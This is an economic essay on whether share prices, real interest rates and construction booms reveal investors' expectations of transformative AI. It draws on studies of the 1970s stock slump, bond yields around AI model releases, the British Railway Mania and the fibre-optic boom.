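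Suppose an innovation saves society $100 a year forever. The innovator gets $7 in the first year and 20% less each year after that. At a discount rate of 9%, and with the first payment today, the innovator's payments are worth about $26 and society's savings about $1,211. The innovator's share is therefore about 2%, which is roughly Nordhaus's figure. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again concluded that innovators kept only a tiny fraction of the gains.

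This is an average over a huge number of innovations, many of them small improvements that anyone could copy, so a particular company may keep far more. It also counts only profits beyond an ordinary return on capital. But those profits matter most for a boom, because a company that earns just an ordinary return on its new buildings and machines is worth no more than it spent on them.

The NBER summary suggests that part of the dot-com bubble may have come from investors overestimating how much of an innovation's value the innovator could keep. If so, the boom was still reasonable evidence that investors expected a lot from the internet, even though they were wrong about who would profit.

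Air travel changed the world, but many of its investors did badly. Pan Am and TWA no longer exist, and United, Delta and American all went through bankruptcy between 2002 and 2013. Airlines can buy or lease the same aircraft as their rivals, and once a flight is scheduled an empty seat earns nothing, so they cut fares to fill it, and most of the benefit has gone to passengers.

### Shares that fall because a transformation is coming

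*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the value of the American stock market fell from 113% of GDP to 45% between 1968 and 1974, and stayed there for about ten years. The P/E of the S&P 500 fell from 19.5 to 7.5 in the two years after December 1972. Intel had developed its second computer chip by late 1972, and affordable personal computers appeared within two years, yet anyone judging by these stock prices would have concluded that investors had very little hope for technology.

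Boyan Jovanovic and his co-authors argue that share prices fell because computers were coming. *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market* (Greenwood and Jovanovic, 1999) argues that large old companies stuck with old technologies while the innovators who would replace them were still private. Those innovators added nothing to the value of the stock market until they went public or a listed company bought them. *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (Hobijn and Jovanovic, 2001) turns this into a model in which new equipment destroys the value of old equipment only after a delay, but share prices fall immediately because investors see it coming.

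Suppose the listed companies earn $10 a year and investors expect this to continue forever. At a discount rate of 10%, the companies are worth $100. Investors then learn that private start-ups will take over all their business in ten years and earn $20 a year from it. The listed companies are now worth only $61. Their current profits haven't changed, so their P/E falls from 10 to about 6. The start-ups are worth $77. The two groups together are worth 39% more than before, but the stock market has fallen by 39%.

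Hobijn and Jovanovic assume that investors anticipated the computer revolution by early 1973, that existing companies resisted it, and that takeovers did not force many of them to become efficient until the mid-1980s. Some of the evidence fits these assumptions. The shares that fell most in 1973 and 1974 were in industries that relied heavily on information technology. Households consumed more even though their shares had lost value, as they might if they expected higher incomes later. Small companies' shares outperformed the S&P 500 by a factor of nearly four between 1974 and 1982, and companies already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the market's rise between 1981 and 1996.

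The assumption about early 1973 is hard to believe. Jovanovic infers from the new chips that investors should have known what was coming, but that isn't evidence that they did. Microsoft wasn't founded until 1975 and went public in 1986.

*The Information Technology Revolution and the Puzzling Trends in Tobin's average q* (Peralta-Alva, 2005) found a different problem with using news of better technology to explain why Tobin's q halved in 1973 and 1974. Tobin's q is the market value of companies divided by the cost of replacing their tangible assets. In the paper's model, news that a better technology will arrive later has no effect on q. For q to fall below one, companies would have to stop buying the old kind of equipment altogether, and they still need it while they wait. If the better technology arrives immediately, q can fall as far as it did, but companies then rush to buy the new equipment.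 Investment doubles and output and consumption grow strongly, whereas the American economy actually stagnated.

Peralta-Alva assumed perfect competition, so the companies in his model have no unusual profits for newcomers to take, unlike in the $100 example. He separately looked for signs that newcomers had taken old companies' profits and found little. If anything, industries became more concentrated between 1974 and 1984. The old companies' value relative to sales also started to recover around 1986, but it should have stayed low if newcomers had taken their profits for good.

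Peralta-Alva's model fits the economy better if it also includes a sharp slowdown in the productivity of older technologies. The two shocks together explain a 20% fall in share values in the 2005 draft, and most of the actual fall in the version published in 2007.

### Oil and inflation

The worst of the fall began when oil prices jumped in October 1973. Jovanovic argues that oil was not the cause, because expensive oil should have hurt current profits more than later ones, raising the market relative to GDP, and because oil-intensive industries did not fall further than others. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2007), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973-74*, also found that energy-intensive industries had not suffered most. But they think higher oil prices lowered market values by making energy-intensive equipment obsolete. Industries that later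 cut their energy costs more had tended to lose more market value, though the correlation was only 0.28.

Alpanda and Peralta-Alva's model produced a 24% fall in q, nearly half of the actual fall. In the 2010 version, they attribute a third of the fall to this process, or more than half if they include government subsidies for energy-saving investment. Some energy-saving equipment, such as numerically controlled machines, was itself computerised, so the oil and computer explanations partly overlap.

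In *Inflation, Rational Valuation and the Market*, Modigliani and Cohn (1979) argued that investors were undervaluing stocks because they misunderstood inflation. A share that will pay $5 a year forever in today's money is worth $100 at a real interest rate of 5%. If inflation is 6%, an investor who adds it to the interest rate but forgets that the payments will also rise with inflation will value the share at only about $45. They thought investors were making this mistake and also overlooking that inflation reduces the real value of companies' debts. They estimated that the S&P 500, which stood at 100 at the end of 1977, should have been at 200.

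Later research supports the idea that inflation leads investors to misprice stocks. The San Francisco Fed's *Inflation-Induced Valuation Errors in the Stock Market* describes studies that found stock prices tended to be too low when expected inflation was high, as in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and too high when expected inflation was low. *Inflation Illusion and Stock Prices* reports that inflation explains almost 80% of the variation in mispricing over time. But its measure of mispricing depends on a model of dividends and risk, so the joint-hypothesis problem applies here too.

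Inflation seems to explain the long slump better than computers do. It also explains the recovery, because inflation fell in the 1980s, and it doesn't require investors in 1973 to have foreseen the personal computer. It doesn't explain as well why companies listed in 1968 contributed so little to the recovery, since lower inflation should have helped old and new companies alike.

Even if computers explain only a small part of what happened in the 1970s, a coming transformation could still lower share prices when the companies that will profit from it are private. A weak stock market is therefore not good evidence that investors expect little from a technology.

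### Higher profits without faster growth

Greenwood and Jovanovic read the late-1990s boom as an optimistic forecast of profits, and so of economic growth, as long as other things such as capital's share of income stayed the same. If that share rises, profits can rise without any extra growth. For example, if profits are 10% of national income and another 5% of national income moves from wages to profits, profits rise by half. The economy would have to grow one percentage point a year faster than otherwise for about 41 years to raise profits as much through growth alone.

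Paul Krugman, writing in November 2026 after AI shares had fallen sharply, considered whether AI could raise profits by speeding up productivity growth or by reducing workers' share of national income. He found little sign of the first so far, since American productivity was growing only slightly faster than its 20-year average. Workers' share had already fallen substantially, and he expected AI to reduce it further, other things equal. A large enough shift of income from workers to profits would itself change the structure of the economy, but it would mislead a forecaster who took high share prices as a sign of faster growth to come.

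A company can also profit by taking another's customers, as Google and Facebook did in advertising. Looking at the whole stock market partly corrects for this, because one listed company's gain offsets another's loss, but the losers may be private or foreign.

### Whether AI companies can keep their profits

Krugman was willing to assume that AI would raise total profits a great deal. He still doubted that today's leading AI companies would be the ones to earn them. They face competition from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and he writes that Chinese models of this kind offer most of the performance of the best models at a fraction of the cost. In his view, investors had been valuing the companies building AI as future Microsofts, when they might turn out to be future WorldComs. (WorldCom was a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002, although accounting fraud played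 a part in that too.)

Nordhaus estimates that innovators keep only 2.2% of the gains from their innovations. Krugman calculates that if the value of American shares relative to GDP returned to its 2019 level, shareholders would lose about $25 trillion, or 80% of GDP. If investors were counting on AI to justify that whole amount, and AI companies could keep only 2.2% of the gains, the gains would have to be worth more than $1,100 trillion today. At a discount rate of 9%, that means roughly $100 trillion a year, over three times American GDP. AI companies sell to the whole world, and not all of the $25 trillion depends on AI, but few investors can have expected gains that large. If they were pricing in AI profits at all, they must have expected AI's owners to keep a far larger share of the gains than innovators usually do.

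Companies with the best AI models might stay profitable even if competitors offer models that perform almost as well, because a slightly worse model may be a poor substitute. Suppose each failed task costs a customer $100 to fix. A model that fails 10% of the time adds an average of $10 to the cost of each task, while one that fails 5% of the time adds $5. The customer would pay up to $5 more per task for the better model, even if the other were free. Very few companies can afford to train the best models, and those that give models away may not keep paying to develop them. Customers who have built their procedures around one system may also find it expensive to switch. If a leading model speeds up research on its successor, the company that owns it could extend its lead.

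However, most of these advantages would help several leading companies at once, and those companies would still compete. If two of them offered the 5% failure rate, competition could drive the $5 premium down towards the cost of running the models. Lasting market power on the scale of Microsoft's probably requires one company to get clearly ahead and stay there.

Share prices can move sharply on news about competition alone. If a cheap open-weight model matched the best models, shares in the leading companies would probably fall, but more people could afford to use AI and its effect on the economy might be larger. If one company gained a monopoly, its shares would probably rise, but higher prices might reduce AI's effect on the economy.

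### Extinction, expropriation and abundance

Some of the outcomes that matter most to AI forecasters would leave shares worth little to the people who own them. Suppose a share is worth $100 if AI changes little, $300 if AI makes the company very profitable, and nothing if AI leads to a disaster for shareholders. An investor who is sure AI will change little would pay $100. Another sees a 40% chance of little change, a 20% chance of high profits and a 40% chance of disaster. She would also pay $100, because 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 300 = 100.

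Fear of human extinction is particularly hard to detect in share prices. An investor who fears it has little reason to swap her shares for cash or gold, which would be just as useless to her afterwards. Short selling wouldn't help her either, since she wouldn't be alive to collect the profit. She might sell shares to spend more while she can, but that would affect bond yields as well as share prices.

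Expropriation means shareholders lose their property while the economy carries on. A government might nationalise AI companies or tax away most of their profits, and would be more likely to do so if AI became extremely powerful. Investors who expected this would pay less for AI shares the more capable they thought the technology would become. Unlike extinction, expropriation would give them a reason to move their money into assets they expected to keep.

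With abundance, shareholders keep their profits but have little use for them. Chen's model of AI shares assumes a level of risk aversion at which a person who consumes ten times as much as before values an extra dollar only a ten-thousandth as much. Even if a company's dividends became 100 times as large, they would be worth only 1% as much to her as today's. This result depends heavily on the assumption. If the value of an extra dollar fell only in proportion to the rise in consumption, to a tenth, the same dividends would be worth ten times as much to her as today's. Even with abundance, people might also want to be richer than others, because land and other scarce things would still go to the highest bidder.

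Share prices can tell a forecaster more about outcomes between these extremes, where AI changes the economy but people survive, keep their property and still want more money. Even there, high profits and economic transformation don't have to go together:

| | High profits for the companies involved | Low profits for the companies involved |
|---|---|---|
| **High transformation** | Computer software, which made Microsoft very profitable for decades | Air travel, which bankrupted many large airlines |
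| **Low transformation** | Facebook's advertising business, which took much of its revenue from other media | 3D television, which manufacturers had largely abandoned by 2017 |

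## What interest rates say about expected transformation

A government bond pays the same amount whichever AI company succeeds, and whether the gains go to shareholders or customers. A forecaster who uses bond prices therefore doesn't need premise 4, which links the owners' profits to the technology's effect on the economy. Bond prices may also reveal a fear of extinction, which is hard to detect in share prices. For these reasons, some economists have looked for beliefs about transformative AI in real interest rates, which are interest rates after subtracting expected inflation.

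### Why people who expect to be rich save less

Suppose a woman earns $50,000 this year and is sure she will earn $500,000 next year. An extra thousand dollars will matter much less to her next year than it does now, so she has little reason to save and would probably like to borrow. If most people expect to become much richer, many want to borrow and few want to lend, so interest rates rise until enough people agree to lend. Fear of human extinction should raise interest rates too, because people have little reason to save if neither they nor their heirs will live to spend the money.

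Economists summarise this in a rule:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth) + yearly extinction risk

Impatience is the yearly return people require for waiting when they expect to be no richer or poorer. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people consume more. When someone's consumption doubles, she values an extra dollar half as much if her aversion is 1, and a quarter as much if it is 2. With impatience of 1%, aversion of 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that growth was about to jump to 30%, the rate would be 31%.

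Investors who are unsure have to average over the possible futures. After ten years of 30% growth, people would consume about 14 times as much as today, compared with 1.2 times after ten years of normal growth. A bond's payment would then be worth only about 9% as much to its owner as in the normal case. A 5% chance of this lowers the price of a ten-year bond by about 4.6%, which raises its yield, the yearly return to someone who buys it today and keeps it, by about half a percentage point. The same method gives the other yields here:

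| What investors believe | Real yield on a ten-year bond |
|---|---|
| Growth will stay at 2% | 3.0% |
| 5% chance that growth jumps at once to 30% | 3.5% |
| 20% chance that growth jumps at once to 30% | 5.1% |
| 5% chance of extinction within ten years | 3.5% |

A small chance of transformation would be very hard to see in interest rates. A 5% chance of transformation can't take more than 5% off a bond's price, however fast the economy would then grow. On a thirty-year bond, that adds at most 0.17 points to the yearly yield. Putting investors' average growth forecast into the rule would therefore give too high a rate. With a 5% chance of 30% growth, the average forecast is 3.4%, and the rule would give an interest rate of 4.4%.

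### Low rates and long timelines

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out in *AGI and the EMH* (efficient market hypothesis) that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. In their view, either markets are right and transformative AI is unlikely within that time, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will arrive.

Later that year they expanded the argument into a paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). Its definition of transformative AI is much stricter than most, requiring either world output growth of more than 30% a year or human extinction. The prospect of either should raise interest rates, but extinction would hurt shares and fast growth might not help them. If dividends grow as fast as the economy and aversion is 1, faster growth raises the discount rate and dividend growth equally, so shares are worth 100 times dividends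 whether growth is 2% or 30%. With an aversion of 2 instead, the jump to 30% would cut their value from 33 times dividends to about 3.

Earlier studies had often found that growth and real interest rates were only weakly related, or even that rates were lower when growth was higher. But many of them used short-term rates, which central banks adjust to manage the economy, and had to estimate expected inflation. Chow and colleagues instead used long-term inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher real yields tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. However, these growth periods overlap heavily. The American yields begin in 1999 and the growth figures end in 2022, so only four year-end American yields can be compared with a full 20 years of later growth.

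Their second source was a collection of professional forecasts from 89 countries over about 30 years, which let them subtract expected inflation from the yields on ordinary bonds. The results were similar. Together, the two sources are reasonable evidence that higher expected growth raises long-term rates, but the data come from economies with ordinary growth rates, so they can't show whether the relationship still holds at 30% growth.

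Someone who believes in short timelines and thinks the market is wrong could bet against long-term bonds. At a real yield of 2.75%, an inflation-linked bond that pays $100 in thirty years costs about $44. If other investors came to see a 20% chance of explosive growth or extinction, the price would fall to about $35, and a short seller would make roughly $9 before costs. The money would be of little use to her after either event, so she is betting that other investors will change their minds well before then. She could lose money for years even if she is right about the technology. Another option is to borrow for thirty years at today's rates and spend the money now, though few people can borrow as cheaply as a government.

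### Reasons to save anyway

AI might also frighten people into saving more. PIMCO, an investment company that specialises in bonds, suggests that households at greater risk of job loss could save more as a precaution, which would push interest rates down. For this to happen, people would have to fear becoming poorer, not just be unsure whether they will be comfortable or extremely rich.

Even a mild form of that fear could lead to enough precautionary saving to hide a modest expectation of transformation. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of 30% growth raised the ten-year yield to 3.5%. If investors also see a 5% chance that they will be consuming half as much as normal in ten years, the yield falls back to about 3.0%. At an aversion of 2, it would fall to about a percentage point below normal. At an aversion of 1, a 20% chance of explosive growth would stay hidden only if investors saw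 a nearly equal chance of ending up half as rich.

A higher risk of extinction makes spending more attractive than it would otherwise be, because a holiday this year is enjoyable even if the world ends next year, while savings are useful only if it doesn't. One could also object that people should perhaps plan only for futures in which they survive, just as a card player who can win only if the next card is an ace should play as if it will be. But the player loses without an ace whatever they do, whereas people can enjoy what they spend before an extinction. People may not reason this way about extinction, although Chow and colleagues review research showing that people's risk of dying affects how much they save.

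The rule also treats everyone as one household that shares in the growth. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, has built a model that drops this assumption. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces his summary, in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero, and the extra return on shares over safe assets grows from 6% to more than 20%.

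Suppose the owners of AI companies expect their consumption to grow by 30% a year, while workers expect theirs to shrink by 2% a year. If workers set the price of bonds, the rule gives a real interest rate of minus 1% during a boom. Heavy borrowing by the owners would push that rate up, but banks may not lend against wealth the owners don't yet have, and the owners may not want large debts if that wealth is uncertain. The objection therefore seems strong, especially if people expect AI to replace workers.

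Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) also objected that economic growth is "not really one thing". If growth consists largely of new products, for example, an extra dollar may keep more of its value than the rule assumes. A rich person in 1900 had little use for another carriage but might have paid a great deal for antibiotics. People who expect AI to produce a cure for ageing might save to afford it.

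Perhaps most investors have never thought about the question. Prices can still reflect the possibility of transformation, but only if the investors who believe in it have enough money to affect them. In the simplest models, bond prices reflect the average belief, weighted by wealth. If people with a tenth of all wealth put the chance of an immediate jump to 30% growth at 50%, and everybody else puts it at zero, the ten-year yield is 3.5%, the same as if everyone put it at 5%. A low yield is therefore compatible with strong belief among a minority, including people in the AI industry, but it would still show that most wealth belongs to people who don't expect such a jump or haven't thought about it.

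People might also save more to own part of the AI economy. In Maresca (2025), *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, AI replaces all human labour, and each household receives a share of the AI workers in proportion to the capital it owns when they arrive. Households save more to get ahead of each other, but because they all do so, none gains an advantage. One-year interest rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, even though the extra saving might be expected to lower them.

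Rates rise because capital now brings both an ordinary return and a claim on future AI workers. Bonds bring only the return, so they have to pay more to attract lenders. If wealth of any kind secured that claim, bonds would too, and they would not need to pay extra. The saving race therefore helps the interest-rate test only if AI's gains go to people who own the right assets, rather than to people who are simply rich.

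### How yields move when AI models come out

Many things affect the level of interest rates, so changes around AI news may be easier to interpret. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied yields on US government bonds around the release of major AI models. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower about six weeks after the release. The fall began before the release, perhaps because outside testers already had access to some of the models.

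Andrews and Farboodi then used Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, to separate good news from bad. The median forecast date for the arrival of general artificial intelligence moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier. If investors had taken faster progress to mean faster growth for everyone, the rule implies that yields would have risen.

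With only 30 dates, and plenty of other news, this could be chance. The paper uses three tests:

1. Replace the real release dates with random dates from the same years, repeat this 5,000 times, and see how often yields move as much as they actually did.
2. Keep the release dates but pair them with yields from up to 199 trading days earlier or later. This allows for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's. It leaves out releases after early July 2025, because there is too little later data.
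3. Rank the releases by how far the Metaculus forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and see whether the two rankings agree more than random rankings would.

The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI releases had no connection with yields, adjusted for testing bonds of many maturities.

| Test | 15 trading days either side of release | 30 trading days either side |
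|---|---|---|
| Random dates, all releases | 4% | 13% |
| Shifted yields, all releases | 8% | 15% |
| Random dates, "faster" releases | 0.7% | 4% |
| Shifted yields, "faster" releases | 3% | 12% |
| Random dates, "slower" releases | 98% | 74% |
| Agreement between rankings | 0.3% | 44% |

The evidence is fairly strong over the shorter window and weak over the longer one, partly because the longer window includes more unrelated news. In 2025 the longer window also left almost no other days to compare the releases with, since practically every trading day that year was within 30 days of a release.

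A few coincidences could also matter in such a small sample. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. Leaving out any one release changes the fall in yields little. When Andrews and Farboodi leave out two or three, yields still fall around the "faster" releases, but for some combinations the result is no longer statistically significant. For longer maturities, the result still holds when they allow for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's share price mostly did not move unusually around the releases.

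### What the falling yields could mean

Under the rule, a fall in yields means that investors expect slower growth or see less risk of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi count both extinction and an economy so rich that money no longer matters as extreme, because a bond would be worthless either way. At an aversion of 2, their simplest model implies that the average release cut expected growth in consumption by 0.049 percentage points a year, or cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. (The second figure is twice the first because the rule multiplies growth by the aversion, but not extinction risk.)

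Over 30 releases, that adds up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected growth, or 2.93 percentage points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Both are hard to believe. The first would cancel most of a normal growth rate of 2%. The second would require that investors in November 2022 saw at least a 2.93% yearly chance of an extreme outcome, or about one in four over a decade, and then became much less worried as AI improved. The totals also leave out whatever investors learned between releases.

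Human extinction would make ordinary and inflation-linked Treasuries equally worthless, so a change in that risk alone should move their prices in the same proportion. Prices of long-term ordinary Treasuries rose more than those of inflation-linked ones, so investors must have changed their minds about something else too, possibly future inflation.

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No" when the 2025 version of the paper came out. The 2026 version concludes that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, since AI releases move the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI. The newer reading seems better, but it doesn't show that investors expect anything like 30% growth. AI could affect Treasury yields through jobs, saving or taxes even if it changes the economy much less than that.

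Maresca's model of unequal gains is one such explanation. In the model, good news about AI makes shareholders richer but lowers the consumption workers expect, and workers who fear for their incomes buy more safe bonds. Ricardo Caballero, an economist at MIT, argues that AI mainly enriches wealthy households, which save much of what they gain, so rates fall even if almost everyone expects to be better off.

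A third explanation, which Kung and Paron argue for in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, is that faster growth makes US government debt safer. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity grows 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly over the next decade, the government will collect $572 billion less in revenue, but its mandatory spending, on programmes such as pensions and health care, will fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth has the opposite effect. They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would raise the value of government debt by $1.3 trillion and lower Treasury yields by about 0.7 points. If the effect is proportional, the 0.1-point fall in yields around AI releases would require only about 0.014 points of extra growth.

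This makes the size of the fall easier to explain, but bondholders would benefit only if Congress let the extra revenue reduce the debt. Kung and Paron note that tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the budget surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against a US government default did not clearly change around AI releases. It should have fallen if investors thought the debt had become safer.

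None of these explanations accounts for why yields fell after good news about AI but didn't rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news wasn't really bad. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will reach human level before 2040, the forecast rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the "faster" releases and 0.5 points around the "slower" ones. Most of these increases came in 2022 and 2023, because by autumn 2023 forecasters already put the chance above 95%.

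### Open-weight models

*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) adds open-weight models, which Andrews and Farboodi's main sample leaves out. It covers 23 open-weight and 24 closed releases between late 2022 and 2025. Long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points around the closed releases and rose by about as much around the open ones. For all 47, the change was close to zero.

Investors may think open-weight models spread the gains more widely, which would fit Maresca's explanation. Under that explanation, yields should fall if closed models enrich a few owners and rise if cheap open models make most people richer. Companies might also borrow more to build their own systems around open models. But the two kinds of model use similar technology, so the difference could instead come from other events that coincided with the releases. Björkegren stresses how little data there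 is.

His results also weaken the case that yields respond to the pace of AI progress. He found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus forecast earlier and those that moved it later, and model performance made no meaningful difference either. Andrews and Farboodi found a clear difference by forecast in a sample that includes only closed models and runs a few months longer. When they added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek, the pattern remained but was less statistically significant. Because the result is this sensitive to the choice of models, it is not yet a reliable guide to what investors believe about AI.

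### Long-term yields in 2026

In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on March 31, 2026, Halperin put the thirty-year real interest rate at 2.75%, its highest level in 20 to 25 years but still within the historical range. He took this as evidence that investors were not confidently predicting explosive growth in the next two or three decades. He also said that even growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates.

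Long-term rates had risen by 3 or 4 percentage points since the depths of the pandemic. At an aversion of 1, the rule would predict the same rise if investors had come to expect growth to be permanently 3 or 4 points faster. Halperin thought central banks' fight against inflation was the more likely cause, though he added that borrowing by AI companies was probably pushing rates up too.

Ordinary Treasury yields, which include expected inflation, rose further in the spring. Metrobank's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* reports that in May the thirty-year yield reached its highest level since 2007. It cites AI investment, fear of inflation and changing expectations about the Federal Reserve as reasons. Karoui's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* attributes the rise since late February far more to expected central bank policy than to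 AI.

In late August, before the autumn fall in AI shares, yields were still under upward pressure. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists inflation, doubts about the Federal Reserve's credibility and especially the growing US debt among the causes. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, the government was running a deficit of almost $2 trillion a year and had to persuade investors to buy the extra bonds. Yields were also rising in most of the other G7 countries, so American causes alone can't fully explain the rise.

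AI companies compete with the government for investors. Fortune (2026) reports that American companies with good credit ratings issued about $1.7 trillion of bonds between January and July, 27% more than a year earlier. The market strategist Ed Yardeni argues that investors were so keen on AI companies' bonds that the gap between the yields on those bonds and on Treasuries hardly widened. Instead, Treasury yields rose. If he is right, AI raised interest rates because a few companies wanted to borrow, not because households expected to be rich.

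Inflation-linked bonds remove most of the problem of expected inflation, but a forecaster still has to decide what the real yield would be without AI. With aversion of 1, normal growth of 2% and impatience of 1%, it would be 3.0%, so a yield of 2.75% implies no expectation of transformation. With impatience of 0.5%, the same yield is consistent with a 7% chance of explosive growth or extinction within about twenty years, and with no impatience, a 20% chance. Even with no impatience, a 50% chance would require a yield of at least 4.3%, so in this model bond investors are clearly less confident than people who expect AI to transform the world soon.

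## Construction booms as evidence

Bond investors as a group may not expect AI to transform the economy soon, but a few technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on buildings and chips to run it. Construction spending looks like better evidence of belief than buying shares does, because it is harder to reverse. An investor who loses faith in a railway company can sell her shares the same day, but a company would struggle to sell a half-built tunnel. Anyone who pays for the tunnel presumably expects it to earn the money back, so premise 2, that buyers value what the asset will pay, should be safer for construction than for shares.

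That argument assumes that the people who decide to build are spending their own money and can't pass the risk on to someone else. Promoters can earn fees for launching a railway that never pays a dividend, managers can spend their shareholders' profits, and investors can sell their claims on an unfinished line. Construction also takes years, so this year's spending may reflect what people believed when they signed the contracts.

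### The British Railway Mania

In the 1840s Parliament had to approve every new British railway, and *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) uses these approvals as a measure of serious speculation. Parliament authorised 91 miles of line in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, then 1,354 in 1847 and only 8 in 1850. About a third of the lines authorised in the boom were never built, but the network still grew from around 2,000 miles at the end of 1843 to more than 6,000 in 1850.

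British railway spending peaked at £44 million in 1847, when the government's budget was about £50 million. That was roughly 7% of GDP, equivalent to over $1 trillion in the United States in 2009. The railways employed about twice as many construction labourers that year as the British Army had soldiers, and almost all the money came from individual investors, as Odlyzko notes.

Most investors paid for their shares in instalments. For a £50 share in a new line, an investor might put down £5, and the company would call for the other £45 as construction went on. If people expected a fully paid share to be worth £50, the part-paid share was worth £5, because its owner still had to pay £45. If they came to expect £55, the part-paid share doubled in value to £10. If they expected £45, it was worth nothing, and if they expected less than that, its owner would have had to pay someone to take it.

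An investor who had paid only 10% of a railway share's full price could double their money or lose it all if opinion of the railway's value changed by 10%. These part-paid shares suited people who hoped to sell before the company called for the next instalment. A forecaster who looked only at their prices would have greatly overestimated how much opinions about railways had changed.

The instalments also kept construction going after enthusiasm had faded. Speculation peaked in autumn 1845, but spending peaked two years later. Even in 1850, after shareholders had suffered heavy losses, companies spent more than in any year before 1845. Suppose a line costs £1 million to build, the company has already spent £700,000, and the finished line is now expected to be worth only £400,000. The project will lose money overall, but spending the last £300,000 still makes sense because it produces a line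 worth more than that. Heavy spending late in a boom may therefore show only that builders would rather finish their projects than abandon them.

### What railway investors could have known

Established lines had sometimes paid dividends of 10%. Railways would have needed another £4.4 million of profit a year to earn 10% on the £44 million they spent in 1847 alone. If running costs took half of revenue, they would have needed £8.8 million more a year in fares and freight charges, about as much as the whole network was then taking in.

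Promoters justified such hopes using "traffic takers", who counted the people and goods already moving along a route and estimated how many more a railway would attract. The demand estimates of the 1830s were surprisingly accurate, but the method did not account for competition between railways. Two companies planning lines between the same towns could both count the same passengers. Damodaran found a similar problem in online advertising, where each company's expected revenue could look plausible on its own but not when he added them all together.

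Odlyzko argues that investors had trustworthy figures showing there would not be enough traffic, and that they ignored them for several years, until the lines opened. Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had originally cost £50, once reached £120, and were down to £20 by the end of 1849. In 1855 the *Economist* praised the railways as engineering but wrote that "commercially, they are great failures".

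The economic historians Gareth Campbell and John Turner think investors were less naive than this. Their research suggests that dividends, growth and risk explain railway share prices throughout the Mania without assuming a bubble, and that inexperienced investors played a smaller part than popular accounts claim. Odlyzko, by contrast, describes most of the investors as new to the share market.

The disagreement about prices is smaller than it seems. Suppose a share pays £10 a year and investors require 5%, so it costs £200. A few years later the dividend falls to £3 and the price to £60. The price was in line with the dividend on both dates, yet anyone who bought at £200 lost 70%. Investors may have valued current dividends sensibly but failed to foresee that competition from new lines would reduce them. The Mania would then be fair evidence of what investors expected from railways, but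 premise 5, that the expectations are well founded, would fail.

Investors also had a good reason to distrust sceptics. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes a railway mania in the 1830s that was about half the size of the one in the 1840s. It seemed to end badly in 1837, but the lines opened and made money for their shareholders. Someone who sold in 1837, believing railways were a bubble, would have regretted it by 1844. In Odlyzko's view, the delusions of the 1840s grew out of this experience. The most influential critics of the second mania also misunderstood the danger it posed, so their warnings persuaded few people and may have encouraged investment.

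### Fibre and the hundred-day claim

In the late 1990s, executives at WorldCom, whose subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest internet networks, said internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The US Department of Commerce repeated the claim in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow to about 12.6 times its size in a year. In a talk in May 2000, Mike O'Dell of UUNET said traffic had grown a million-fold between 1993 and 1999, and predicted it would grow at least a million-fold again in the next five years.

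Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, then researchers at AT&T, collected what data they could find on internet traffic. In 1995 and 1996, when the web was first spreading, traffic had grown about as fast as WorldCom claimed, doubling every 100 days, but from 1997 it only about doubled each year. Over three years, annual doubling multiplies traffic by eight, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by almost 2,000.

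Simple arithmetic should have raised doubts about the forecast. Coffman and Odlyzko estimated that American networks carried at least 10,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1999. A million times that is about 36 terabytes a month for every American, enough for each person to watch about 16 high-definition films at once, day and night.

Telecoms companies spent on the order of $100 billion on new long-distance fibre networks in the United States, according to Odlyzko. Better equipment let each strand carry many colours of light, each with its own signal, so capacity grew even faster than the length of cable. After the crash, only a few per cent of the fibre was carrying traffic. That figure overstates the waste somewhat, because digging a trench costs much more than putting extra strands in it. But 360networks, Global Crossing, Williams Communications and WorldCom could not pay their debts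 and went bankrupt in 2001 or 2002.

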